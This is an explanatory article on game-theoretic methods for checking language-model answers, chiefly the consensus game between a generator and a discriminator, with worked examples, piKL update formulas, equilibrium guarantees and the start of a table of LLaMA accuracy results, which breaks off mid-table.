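# Game-theoretic checks on language models: yes-or-no questioning and generator-discriminator agreement

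## What does it mean for a language model to disagree with itself?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, assigns a probability to everything that could come next in a text. The same model can write an answer to a question or judge an existing answer. Game-theoretic checks on language models treat these two roles as players in a game. The generator is the model, or the way of querying it, that produces an answer. The verifier is any model, or way of querying one, that judges an answer, and its yes-or-no judgement is called the verdict. Researchers use the agreement between the two, or the verdicts alone, to choose better answers and to test whether a model has understood a text or whether a source supports the text.

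These methods exist because the two jobs often give conflicting results. Quanta Magazine's *Game Theory Can Make AI More Correct and Efficient* illustrates the conflict with the questions "What's the capital of Peru?" and "Is Lima the capital of Peru?" A person who can answer the first can answer the second, but a language model may reply "Lima" to the first and "no" to the second. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues report a similar conflict in arithmetic in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (2023). In September 2023, ChatGPT gave 15 as the answer to 7+8, then labelled "7+8=15" false.

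### Scoring an answer and reading a verdict

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the question and on the tokens before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

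Suppose "Lima" were split into two pieces, and the model gave the first a probability of 0.8 and the second a probability of 0.95 given the first. The answer's score would be the product, 0.76.

*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to use such probabilities to rank a candidate set, the finite list of possible answers a method chooses from. For the capital of Peru, the list might be Lima, Cusco, Arequipa and Trujillo. In generative querying, the model receives the question, the list and a prompt for a correct answer, and each candidate's score is the probability that the model produces it. In discriminative querying, the model receives the question with a single candidate and a prompt for a judgement, so four candidates take four queries. Each candidate's score is the probability that the model answers "correct".

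The same city should come first in both rankings. A higher generative probability for Lima leaves less for other texts, but in its verdicts the model can say yes to all four cities or to none. Jacob and colleagues point out that generative scores mislead when the probability is spread thinly over several contradictory answers, and that discriminative scores can depend on small details of wording.

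A verdict need not be a bare word. The model gives some probability to "yes" and some to "no", and their ratio shows how firmly it leans. Because "Yes", "yes" and the same words with a leading space are separate tokens, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, add the variants together before taking the logarithm of the ratio:

$$\text{log-odds} = \log \frac{\sum P(\text{yes variants})}{\sum P(\text{no variants})}$$

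If the "yes" variants have a total probability of 0.6 and the "no" variants 0.3, the log-odds are log 2, or about 0.69. A positive value means the model leans towards yes. Calculating the log-odds requires access to the model's probabilities. Researchers who have only the finished reply take its "yes" or "no" as the verdict and can't tell how strongly the model leaned.

Rodriguez and colleagues found conflicts in both directions in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The model answered "yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals, but "mammal" scored so low as a continuation of "A poodle is a kind of" that the pair ranked 554th among all the examples in the test. Conversely, "fruit" was the most likely next token after "Olives are a kind of", but the model answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit.

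The low generative score in the poodle case may reflect how rarely people call a poodle "a kind of mammal". *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". Both correctly name a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, and a good verifier should accept both, but a good generator would not produce them equally often. The same goes for helium and oganesson as examples of a noble gas. A valid answer that a model rarely writes is therefore not by itself a contradiction. The olive case is a clear contradiction because the model puts an answer first and then rejects it.

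### How often the two conflict

The most quoted disagreement rates come from tests of LLaMA, a family of open models that Meta released in early 2023. *Truth or Deceit?* (Zhang, Zang and Kainz, 2024) compared the models' generative and discriminative rankings on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The rankings disagreed on 59.7% of questions on average.

| Questions | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
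| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 69.0% | 60.6% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 56.1% | 46.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 65.9% | 59.1% |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 62.0% | 58.8% |

Two rankings that each picked one of four options at random would differ 75% of the time. On MMLU, the smaller LLaMA model picked the right option for only 30.4% of questions generatively and 40.4% discriminatively, so much of that 69% is one poor guess differing from another. ARC-Easy is more informative, since the larger model was right 71.2% of the time with one method and 65.0% with the other. If the two methods had made their mistakes independently, with wrong picks spread evenly over the remaining options, they would have agreed on about half the questions, close to the 54% on which they did agree. The two ways of querying one model behaved almost like two separate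 models, which is a good reason to try combining them.

Those models are now out of date, and later measurements mostly show less disagreement. In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) had five models write two true and two false statements about each of 1,000 films, then judge the same statements with the labels removed. Excluding "I don't know" replies, the verdicts matched the models' own labels 98.9% of the time for GPT-5, 97.1% for Grok-4, 94.3% for Gemini 2.5, 93.4% for Claude Opus 4 and 91.7% for DeepSeek's reasoning model. The test is fairly easy, since an invented plot twist in a famous film is not hard to spot.

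Disagreement returns on harder tests. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, on twelve kinds of task in which the model writes something to a specification and then judges whether the result meets it. In a sample of 200 items, each run five times, the most common outcome was agreement for 83% of items and disagreement for 17%. Agreement varied widely by task. When asked to write a valid example of a concept, the models endorsed their own examples 94% of the time. When asked to give a right answer with a deliberately incomplete explanation, they later judged the explanation incomplete only 46% of the time. In another task, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right option, and then had to solve it. The ten models averaged 0.40 on a scale where 0 is guessing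 and 1 is perfect agreement, although they had all answered the original questions correctly. A low score could come from errors in either the rewriting or the solving, and the score alone can't distinguish them.

Models can also disagree with themselves about facts that appear rarely in their training data. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games played around 2013. It produced the right score for 50% of them. When shown the right score, it accepted it 80% of the time, and when shown a wrong one, it rejected it 88% of the time. So for at least 30% of the games, the model accepted a correct score that it had not produced. This difference between how well a model produces correct answers and how well it recognises them is called a generator-verifier gap.

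A model's yes-or-no verdicts can also conflict with one another. Davidson and colleagues trained open models on invented facts, then on altered versions of those facts. The models switched to writing the new answer but still accepted the old one. Asked to name a country's capital, for example, such a model would give the new city, but it would say yes if asked whether either city was the capital.

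As of 2026, strong models mostly agree with themselves on familiar material, so the claim that language models contradict themselves on most questions is greatly overstated. Disagreement persists on obscure facts and awkwardly specified tasks, where a check would also be most useful.

### Consistency, accuracy, calibration and support

Consistency is a relation between a model's answers, so measuring it does not show whether those answers are true. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, formalise it as a function that takes related questions and a model's replies, and returns 0 if the replies fit together and −1 if they do not. If a model is asked for the capital of Peru, "Lima" followed by "yes, Lima is the capital" returns 0, but so does "Cusco" followed by "yes, Cusco is the capital", even though Cusco is wrong. Computing the result requires no knowledge of Peru, which is why consistency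 is so attractive where no answer key exists.

An answer is accurate if it matches the world, as "Lima" does here and "Cusco" does not. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it puts 70% on "yes" when asked whether each of a hundred answers is correct, about seventy of them should be. Pres and colleagues count calibration as a kind of consistency between a model's description of itself and its behaviour, but note that measuring it, unlike most of their other examples, requires outside knowledge of which answers are correct. Calibration does not guarantee accuracy. A model that picks among four cities at random and reports 25% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated but wrong about three-quarters of the time.

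A claim is supported if it follows from a given source, whether or not the source is true. If an old leaflet lists a museum's opening time as nine, it supports the claim "the museum opens at nine" even if the museum now opens at ten. *When Verification Fails* (2026) distinguishes checking for support, in which a verifier compares a claim with outside evidence, from self-verification, in which a model checks its own reasoning without new information.

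Published measures do not always distinguish these properties. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compares a model's short answer to a factual question with what it says about the same fact in a long answer, and counts the two as aligned if both are right or both are wrong. Two different wrong answers, such as "Cusco" in one and "Trujillo" in the other, would therefore count as aligned, though an ordinary reader would call them contradictory.

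A model can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, most easily by approving every answer it generates. Li and colleagues noticed this problem, so in some tasks they asked the generator for a deliberately incorrect answer about half the time, and in others they shuffled the order of two options. A verifier that always replied "correct" would then be consistent only about 50% of the time. By comparison, GPT-4 was consistent on 75.8% of items in 2023.

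Shared errors are harder to prevent by design. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave the same answer in all five attempts on about 95% to 97% of the 77 questions in an official law school admission test. A majority vote over the five attempts corrected two of Claude's answers and none of the other two models', because the remaining mistakes recurred each time. Something similar happens when a model verifies answers it generated. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports an experiment in which six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. After adjustment for each verifier's general leniency, each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own as when another model had written it.

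Mancoridis and Hitzig found that models with higher scores on their consistency measure repeated more clinician-confirmed medical mistakes, even after controlling for medical exam performance. This counts against choosing a model because it agrees with itself, but it doesn't establish that consistency causes error. The result is a correlation across a small group of models, and within any one model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes on that concept.

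### Signalling games and equilibrium

The signalling game is game theory's standard description of two parties who must settle what a message means. One player sees a hidden fact and sends a message, and the other must infer the fact from the message. For example, the sender sees a coin toss and raises a red or green flag. The receiver, who can't see the coin, guesses heads or tails, and both score a point if the guess is right.

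Suppose the sender raises a red flag for heads and a green flag for tails, and the receiver guesses accordingly. They score every time, so neither can gain by changing strategy alone. If the sender swapped the flags while the receiver kept to the old code, every guess would be wrong. A set of strategies is called a Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, if no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

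The opposite code, green for heads and red for tails, is also an equilibrium and scores just as well. In a bad equilibrium, the sender always raises red and the receiver always guesses heads. They score half the time, but neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The receiver ignores the flag, so raising a different one changes nothing, and the flag carries no information, so no other guess does better. Zhang and colleagues use the term separating equilibrium for the useful kind, in which the sender acts differently when the hidden fact is different.

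In the consensus game of Jacob and colleagues, a generator is told to answer a question correctly or incorrectly, and a discriminator guesses the instruction from the generator's answer. The scoring doesn't depend on whether the answers are true. Asked where Barack Obama was born, the players could use "Nairobi" to signal "correct" and "Honolulu" to signal "incorrect", score every time and be in equilibrium. Agreement is only useful if it starts from what the model already knows, so the game penalises players for straying far from the model's original probabilities.

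### What a yes-or-no answer is for

*Using ideas from game theory to improve the reliability of language models*, an MIT News article on this work, compares the game to two friends, one of whom gives cryptic clues while the other sometimes asks yes-or-no questions about them. The comparison is right about the cooperation but misleading about the questions. The discriminator receives one candidate answer and ends the round by labeling it correct or incorrect, instead of asking questions.

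Each iteration is arithmetic on probabilities that the language model supplied at the start. The players generate no new text and receive no new information about Obama. The number of rounds probably adds to the confusion, because the 5,000 iterations that Jacob and colleagues run, or the roughly 1,000 games per question that Quanta Magazine describes, sound like a long conversation.

The friends' kind of questioning is a separate technique, and yes-or-no answers can be used in three different ways. One is to give a single verdict on a whole text, such as answering "Is this summary correct?" about a short summary of a newspaper report on an election. This takes little compute, but a "no" doesn't show where the fault lies. The consensus game uses this kind of verdict, one for each candidate.

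A fixed checklist splits the judgement into questions written beforehand, such as "Does the report name the same winner?" and "Does the report put turnout at 61%?" The verifier answers every question, whatever its earlier answers were. It can answer them in parallel, and two summaries checked with the same list are easy to compare.

In an adaptive series, each question depends on the replies so far, as in the parlour game Twenty Questions. If the report gives a turnout figure, the next question can be whether it is above 60%; if it gives none, the questioner moves on to the winner. Twenty yes-or-no replies can distinguish at most $2^{20}$ possibilities, a little over a million, whether the questions are adaptive or fixed in advance. Adapting keeps the questions relevant, but one wrong "yes" near the start can make all the later questions about a turnout figure that the report never gave.

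## How does the consensus game bring generator and discriminator into agreement?

A round of the consensus game, as Jacob and colleagues define it, has four moves:

1. A fair coin fixes a hidden value $v$, which is either "correct" or "incorrect".
2. The generator sees $v$ and picks a candidate $y$ from the candidate set.
3. The discriminator sees $y$ but not the coin, and guesses $v$.
4. Both players score 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

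Suppose the question is where Barack Obama was born and the candidates are Honolulu, Chicago and Nairobi. If the generator is given the signal "correct", it might send Honolulu, and each player gets a point if the discriminator replies "correct". If the signal is "incorrect", the generator might send Nairobi, and each player gets a point if the discriminator replies "incorrect".

A player's policy is the set of probabilities with which it acts. Write $\pi_G(y \mid v)$ for the probability that the generator sends $y$ when the coin shows $v$, and $\pi_D(v \mid y)$ for the probability that the discriminator guesses $v$ after seeing $y$. The expected score, or utility, is the same for both players:

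$$u(\pi_G, \pi_D) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{v} \sum_{y} \pi_G(y \mid v)\, \pi_D(v \mid y)$$

The ½ is the probability of each result of the coin toss. The double sum adds up every way the generator can send something that the discriminator reads correctly. The software calculates this average exactly instead of tossing a coin, so the same starting probabilities always give the same result.

### Six codes that score equally well

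The discriminator can firmly label three cities "correct" or "incorrect" in eight ways. Two of these give every city the same label and so convey nothing. Each of the other six allows a perfect score if the generator sends a city with the matching label. Neither player can improve on a perfect score, so all six are equilibria. Only one of them accepts Honolulu and rejects the other two cities. The rest include codes in which "Nairobi" signals "correct" and "Honolulu" signals "incorrect", because the score doesn't depend on what the names mean.

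Equilibrium can make the two players interpret the candidates in the same way, which Jacob and colleagues call coherence. They changed the utility because equilibrium alone can't ensure reasonableness, their term for staying close to the language model's initial probabilities.

### A penalty borrowed from Diplomacy

The change came from research on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and need allies to succeed. A program that learns Diplomacy only by playing copies of itself can develop habits that no human ally would understand. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out that an agent trained from scratch on a cooperative game with free communication would almost certainly not end up speaking English. Its private code could still work well, as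 the Nairobi code does.

Programs that only imitated human Diplomacy players had the opposite fault, in that they were easy to understand but weak. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined imitation with search. Their algorithm, piKL, searches for good moves but penalizes each player for departing from an "anchor policy" learned from human games. With one penalty setting, it predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a much smaller penalty, it outscored the same kind of search without a penalty by about 5% and also predicted human moves better.

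Athul Paul Jacob, lead author of the consensus game paper, also worked on Cicero, Meta's program that reached human-level play in the version of Diplomacy where players negotiate in words. Quanta Magazine reports that the Cicero team had been trying to build the best language model for playing a game, and that Jacob wondered what game would best improve a language model. According to MIT News, the mathematics behind Cicero partly inspired the consensus game.

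In Diplomacy, the anchor is a record of how people play, and staying close to it is useful in itself because the other players are people. The consensus game instead uses the initial policies, which are the language model's own probabilities before the game starts. Staying close to them helps only to the extent that those probabilities were accurate to begin with.

The charge depends on a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities $p$ lies from another set $q$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

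$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{y} p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical, and it grows as $p$ puts more weight on candidates that are unlikely under $q$. If $q$ gives a candidate zero probability and $p$ does not, the divergence is infinite.

Suppose that when the coin shows "correct", a generator initially sends Honolulu with probability 0.30, Chicago with probability 0.50 and Nairobi with probability 0.20. Switching to always sending Honolulu would give a divergence from these initial probabilities of $\log(1/0.30)$, or 1.20, while always sending Nairobi would give $\log(1/0.20)$, or 1.61.

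Each player now maximises its score minus a multiple $\lambda$ of its divergence. For the generator, when the coin shows $v$, the quantity is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{y} \pi_G(y \mid v)\,\pi_D(v \mid y) \;-\; \lambda_G\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_G(\cdot \mid v) \,\|\, \pi_G^{(1)}(\cdot \mid v)\right)$$

where $\pi_G^{(1)}$ is its initial policy. The discriminator has a matching expression for each candidate it might see.

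The penalty is larger for some codes than for others. Suppose that, given "incorrect", the generator initially assigns the three cities probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, and that the discriminator initially gives "correct" a probability of 0.80 for Honolulu and 0.20 for Nairobi. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the two players' penalties total 0.26 if they fully commit to the code "Honolulu for correct, Nairobi for incorrect", and 0.60 if they fully commit to the inverted code. Most of the difference comes from the discriminator, which would have to reverse its fairly confident initial judgments about both cities.

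The size of $\lambda$ sets the balance between agreeing with the other player and staying close to the initial policies. At zero, the players play the plain game with its six equal codes. If $\lambda$ is very large, they barely change their initial policies, so any conflict between them remains.

### Where the starting probabilities come from

The initial policies are not the language model's raw probabilities. The generator needs a policy for "incorrect" as well as for "correct", so Jacob and colleagues query the model twice. For most tasks, the two prompts differ only in their ending, which is "Answer:" in one and "Incorrect Answer:" in the other. For a set of questions about helpful and harmless behaviour, one prompt describes the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and the other describes it as the reverse. They then divide each candidate's probability by the sum of its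 probabilities under both prompts:

$$\pi_G^{(1)}(y \mid x, v) \propto \frac{P(y \mid x, v)}{\sum_{v'} P(y \mid x, v')}$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the results are then rescaled to add up to 1.

To see the effect, suppose the model gives the three cities the following probabilities under the two prompts.

| | Honolulu | Chicago | Nairobi |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "Answer:" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
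| After "Incorrect Answer:" | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| "Answer:" share of the two | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Initial policy for "correct" | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Chicago has the highest raw score, but the model is just as likely to write it when the prompt asks for a wrong answer. Honolulu is three times as likely after "Answer:" as after "Incorrect Answer:", so dividing the first probability by the second ranks Honolulu first.

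This only works if the word "incorrect" changes the model's probabilities. If both prompts gave identical probabilities, every candidate's share would be one half and the initial policy would be uniform, so the game would not use the generator's information about Obama. This is a practical risk, since MIT News reports that the system had trouble with school maths problems because it couldn't generate wrong answers.

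On every task except MMLU, Jacob and colleagues also divide the generator's probability for a candidate by the candidate's probability after the word "Answer:" with no question before it. This reduces the advantage of phrases that are common in any context.

They treat the discriminator in a similar way, but divide across the candidates:

$$\pi_D^{(1)}(v \mid x, y) \propto \frac{P(v \mid x, y)}{\sum_{y'} P(v \mid x, y')}$$

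Suppose a model is biased toward answering "correct" and gives it a probability of 0.90 for Honolulu, 0.80 for Chicago and 0.70 for Nairobi. After the division, these probabilities become about 0.69, 0.50 and 0.37. The ranking stays the same, but the overall bias toward "correct" is gone.

The drawback of that correction is that the game cannot reject the whole list. The formula compares each candidate with an average over the list, so unless all the verdicts are equal, at least one candidate ends up above one half and at least one below it. If every city on the list were wrong and the model rightly rejected them all, the initial policy would still lean towards accepting the least implausible one.

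The list of candidate answers can come from a multiple-choice test or from the model. For open-ended questions, Jacob and colleagues have the model write several answers. At each step, it picks from the 50 most likely tokens, narrowed to the smallest group that holds 90% of the probability. The game then ranks these answers and can't add a better one.

### Learning from regret

The players now have a utility and a starting point, and need a way of finding an equilibrium. Jacob and colleagues use piKL, which belongs to a family of methods that reduce regret. A player's regret is the difference between what it earned over all the rounds so far and what it could have earned by using the best single policy throughout, against the same moves by its opponent. For the generator after $T$ rounds,

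$$\mathrm{Reg}_G^{(T)} = \max_{\pi^*} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ u_G(\pi^*, \pi_D^{(t)}) - u_G(\pi_G^{(t)}, \pi_D^{(t)}) \right]$$

If the generator earned 60 points in 100 rounds and the best fixed policy would have earned 85, its regret is 25, or 0.25 per round. A method is "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as play continues.

The generator has two decisions to make, one for each side of the coin, and the discriminator has one for each candidate, so a question with four options takes six small calculations per round. Each decision can be handled separately, because a player's total regret is low if its regret on each decision is low.

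In each of them, piKL looks at how well every action has done so far. For the generator, the record of a candidate $y$ is half the discriminator's average probability of guessing $v$ after seeing $y$:

$$Q_G^{(t)}(y \mid x, v) = \frac{1}{2t} \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \pi_D^{(\tau)}(v \mid x, y)$$

The next policy combines that record with the initial policy:

$$\pi_G^{(t+1)}(y \mid x, v) \propto \exp\left\{ \frac{Q_G^{(t)}(y \mid x, v) + \lambda_G \log \pi_G^{(1)}(y \mid x, v)}{1/(\eta_G t) + \lambda_G} \right\}$$

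The discriminator's update has the same form but uses the generator's average probabilities. The learning rate $\eta$ controls how quickly a player's policy changes in response to earlier rounds.

In all the main experiments, Jacob and colleagues set both values of $\lambda$ and both values of $\eta$ to 0.1 and ran 5,000 iterations. They didn't tune the settings to each task. With these numbers, the update simplifies to

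$$\pi_G^{(t+1)}(y \mid x, v) \propto \left[ \pi_G^{(1)}(y \mid x, v)\; e^{\,5\,\bar{\pi}_D(v \mid x, y)} \right]^{\,t/(t+100)}$$

where $\bar{\pi}_D$ is the discriminator's average probability so far. The power at the end begins at about 0.01, and raising any set of numbers to so small a power makes them nearly equal. The generator that started at 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20 would therefore play about 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 in the second round, almost as if it had forgotten the question. Its initial beliefs return gradually. The power is one half at round 100 and 0.98 at round 5,000.

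One iteration takes about 40 microseconds with unoptimised code, so 5,000 take about a fifth of a second. The work grows in proportion to the number of candidates. MIT News mentions significant computational challenges because the game has to restart for every question. At this rate, the iterations for 10,000 questions would take a little over half an hour. Running the language model probably takes more computation. For four options, it has to score each candidate under two prompts and judge each candidate once, for a total of 12 evaluations, compared with four for ordinary generative ranking. The model's weights never change, so the method needs no training.

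### What the updates tend towards

As the number of rounds grows, the term $1/(\eta t)$ in the update shrinks to nothing. The denominator becomes $\lambda$, and dividing through by it gives

$$\pi_G(y \mid x, v) \;\propto\; \pi_G^{(1)}(y \mid x, v)\, \exp\left( \frac{\bar{\pi}_D(v \mid x, y)}{2\lambda_G} \right)$$

$$\pi_D(v \mid x, y) \;\propto\; \pi_D^{(1)}(v \mid x, y)\, \exp\left( \frac{\bar{\pi}_G(y \mid x, v)}{2\lambda_D} \right)$$

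Each player ends up with its initial policy, reweighted by how well the other player has responded on average. The learning rate does not appear in this final relation, so it affects only how the players reach it. Maximising the penalised utility directly, with the opponent held fixed, gives the same formula.

The formula also limits how far one player can move the other. The discriminator's average probability lies between 0 and 1, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the exponential lies between 1 and $e^5$, or about 148. The discriminator can therefore change the generator's odds between two candidates by a factor of at most 148, which is enough to reverse a preference of 99 to 1. With $\lambda = 1$ the largest factor would be about 1.65, which is too small to reverse a preference of 2 to 1.

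### A worked example

With the starting numbers above, when the signal is "correct", the generator gives the wrong answer, Chicago, a slightly higher probability than the other cities. The discriminator gives Honolulu a high probability of being correct, Chicago 0.45, and Nairobi a low probability.

To find where the players settle, apply the limiting formulas in turn with $\lambda = 0.1$, first to the generator and then to the discriminator, and repeat. In the first pass, the generator's weights on "correct" are

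$$0.30\,e^{5 \times 0.80} = 16.38, \qquad 0.50\,e^{5 \times 0.45} = 4.74, \qquad 0.20\,e^{5 \times 0.20} = 0.54$$

Dividing each by their total, 21.67, gives 0.76 for Honolulu, 0.22 for Chicago and 0.03 for Nairobi. The discriminator's support has moved Honolulu from second place to a clear first.

The discriminator then updates its probabilities using the generator's new numbers. For Chicago, its weight for "correct" is $0.45\,e^{5 \times 0.219}$, or 1.35, and its weight for "incorrect" is $0.55\,e^{5 \times 0.172}$, or 1.30. Its probability of "correct" rises from 0.45 to 0.51, so it now rates Chicago as more likely correct than incorrect.

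Each cell of the table gives the figures for Honolulu, Chicago and Nairobi, in that order. The last column shows the chance that the players score in a round.

| Stage | Generator on "correct" | Generator on "incorrect" | Discriminator's probability of "correct" | Chance of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.80, 0.45, 0.20 | 52.5% |
| After 1 pass | 0.76, 0.22, 0.03 | 0.03, 0.17, 0.80 | 0.99, 0.51, 0.005 | 87% |
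| After 2 passes | 0.87, 0.13, 0.004 | 0.005, 0.06, 0.94 | 0.997, 0.54, 0.002 | 95% |
| After 8 passes | 0.71, 0.29, 0.003 | 0.005, 0.02, 0.97 | 0.99, 0.76, 0.002 | 95% |
| Settled | 0.41, 0.59, 0.002 | 0.006, 0.007, 0.987 | 0.97, 0.94, 0.002 | 97% |

After two passes, both players strongly favor Honolulu, but the agreement doesn't last. The generator still sends Chicago more often when given "correct" than when given "incorrect", so the discriminator becomes more willing to accept Chicago, and the generator responds by sending it more. After about a dozen passes, the two cities are level. When the numbers stop changing, the generator ranks Chicago first and the discriminator ranks Honolulu first, as they did at the start.

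This happens because the players have three words for only two messages. They have settled on using Honolulu and Chicago to mean "correct" and Nairobi to mean "incorrect". The discriminator now accepts Honolulu and Chicago almost equally, so the generator gains little by preferring one, and its original preference of 0.50 to 0.30 decides how it ranks them. The discriminator's original preference decides its ranking in the same way. The players score more often with this code than they did after two passes.

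The generator and discriminator therefore agree in the consensus game when they give each candidate the same label, even if their favourite candidates differ. Jacob and colleagues allow for this by defining two versions of equilibrium-ranking, which chooses an answer from the final policies. One version picks the candidate the generator most favours when given the label "correct", and the other picks the candidate to which the discriminator assigns the highest probability of "correct". *Wasserstein Equilibrium Decoding for Reliable Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) applies a later decoding game, which requires closer agreement, to questions about medical images. This game rewards the players for ranking the candidates in the same order and stops only when their rankings match, with a further condition meant to prevent collusion on a wrong answer.

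The real algorithm takes a different route, because it averages over everything the players have done since the first round. Run on the same starting numbers, the actual updates reach this point after 5,000 iterations:

| | Honolulu | Chicago | Nairobi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator on "correct" | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.005 |
| Discriminator's probability of "correct" | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.003 |

Both versions of equilibrium-ranking would return Honolulu, but the generator's figure for Honolulu has passed its peak of about 0.72 and is slowly falling. In this example, getting the right answer from the generator depends on stopping at 5,000 rounds, long before the policies settle. The number of rounds can therefore be part of the method, and running the game for longer need not improve the answer. The starting numbers are invented, so the example doesn't show how often this happens with real questions.

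### What the mathematics guarantees

The regret guarantee is the strongest. Bakhtin and colleagues proved that under piKL a player's total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does. With four candidates, the consensus game's settings and payoffs of at most 1, their bound for each of the generator's decisions is about 56 over 5,000 rounds, or 0.011 per round. So the generator could have gained very little over the whole run by sticking to any one policy.

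Low regret for every player leads to a weaker kind of equilibrium than Nash's. Suppose the pair of policies used in each round is recorded, and one round is then drawn at random for the players to repeat. The record is a coarse correlated equilibrium if neither player could do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed policy while the other kept following the draw. It is a regularised coarse correlated equilibrium if the same condition holds when payoffs include the KL penalty. Jacob and colleagues guarantee that the record of play approaches the set of these regularised equilibria.

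Coarse correlated equilibrium can be a weak condition. Suppose there is no penalty and the players use "Honolulu" for correct and "Nairobi" for incorrect in odd rounds, then swap the two in even rounds. They score every time. A player who committed to one code would score only half the time, so their record of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But the generator's average policy on "correct" would be half Honolulu and half Nairobi, which is useless for choosing an answer.

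Equilibrium-ranking uses the players' final policies, so it needs those policies to settle down. Bakhtin and colleagues proved that piKL's policies converge, but only for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In the consensus game, the players win and lose together. In the 2024 version of their paper, Jacob and colleagues state that they have no formal guarantee of convergence. They give a good reason to expect it, though, because the consensus game is a potential game. Any change that helps one player raises a single shared quantity by the same amount, here the common score minus both players' penalties. They also report good convergence in practice.

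In the worked example, each half of a pass also raises that shared quantity. The shift towards Chicago is therefore an improvement by the game's measure, not an arithmetic error.

The remaining guarantee is that the policies stay near their start. Jacob, Wu and colleagues proved an upper limit on how far a player's average policy can diverge from its anchor, and this limit is inversely proportional to $\lambda$. (The appendix to the consensus game paper describes the limit as proportional to $\lambda$, but correctly gives the formula as $1/\lambda$.) At $\lambda = 0.1$ the limit is about 10, which has no effect in the example. Even a generator that put all its probability on Nairobi would have a divergence of only 1.61. The limit could rule out a policy only if some candidate had an initial probability below about 0.00005. The initial policies influence the result through the reweighting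 formula rather than this limit, and the formula lets the players move far from their initial policies.

The formulas behind these results contain no term for truth, although MIT News describes the players as reaching a consensus that accurately reflects reality. Swapping the names Honolulu and Chicago throughout the worked example would leave every number the same. After 5,000 rounds, both players would favour Chicago as Obama's birthplace, with the same 0.71 and 0.99, the same low regret and the same equilibrium guarantee.

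## Does equilibrium-ranking make answers more accurate?

Only tests against an answer key can show whether equilibrium-ranking improves accuracy. Jacob and colleagues ran such tests in 2023 on LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, which have 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). Because these models are old, the results are now mainly of historical interest.

Besides MMLU, ARC and RACE-High, the tests included RACE-Middle, which has reading exercises from middle-school exams, and HHH, which has about 200 multiple-choice questions on helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The model had to write its own answers for two other tests, TruthfulQA, which has over 800 questions designed around popular misconceptions, and GSM8K, which has grade-school maths problems.

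### The simpler methods

Jacob and colleagues compared equilibrium-ranking with four simpler ways of choosing from the same candidates. In the Obama example, the model gave Honolulu, Chicago and Nairobi probabilities of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 after "Answer:". When it judged each candidate, it gave the verdict "correct" probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, respectively.

- Generative ranking picks Chicago, at 0.60.
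- Discriminative ranking picks Honolulu, at 0.90.
- Mutual-information ranking multiplies each city's two scores. The products are 0.27, 0.48 and 0.07, so it picks Chicago.
- Self-contrastive ranking uses the generator's initial policy, which corrects for the scores after "Incorrect Answer:" and puts Honolulu first.

Self-contrastive and discriminative ranking use the two players' initial policies, unchanged. If equilibrium-ranking is more accurate than both, the improvement must come from the 5,000 rounds of play.

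### Multiple-choice results

The table gives the percentage of questions each method got right. The equilibrium-ranking column uses the discriminator's final policy; scores from the generator's final policy are always within 0.7 points of these. The last column is the equilibrium-ranking score minus the score of the better of the two starting policies.

| Test and model | Generative | Mutual information | Self-contrastive | Discriminative | Equilibrium-ranking | Added by the game |
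|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 7B | 30.4 | 33.1 | 30.5 | 40.4 | 39.9 | −0.5 |
| MMLU, 13B | 41.7 | 41.8 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 45.1 | +3.2 |
| ARC-Easy, 7B | 68.2 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 52.5 | 71.5 | +2.0 |
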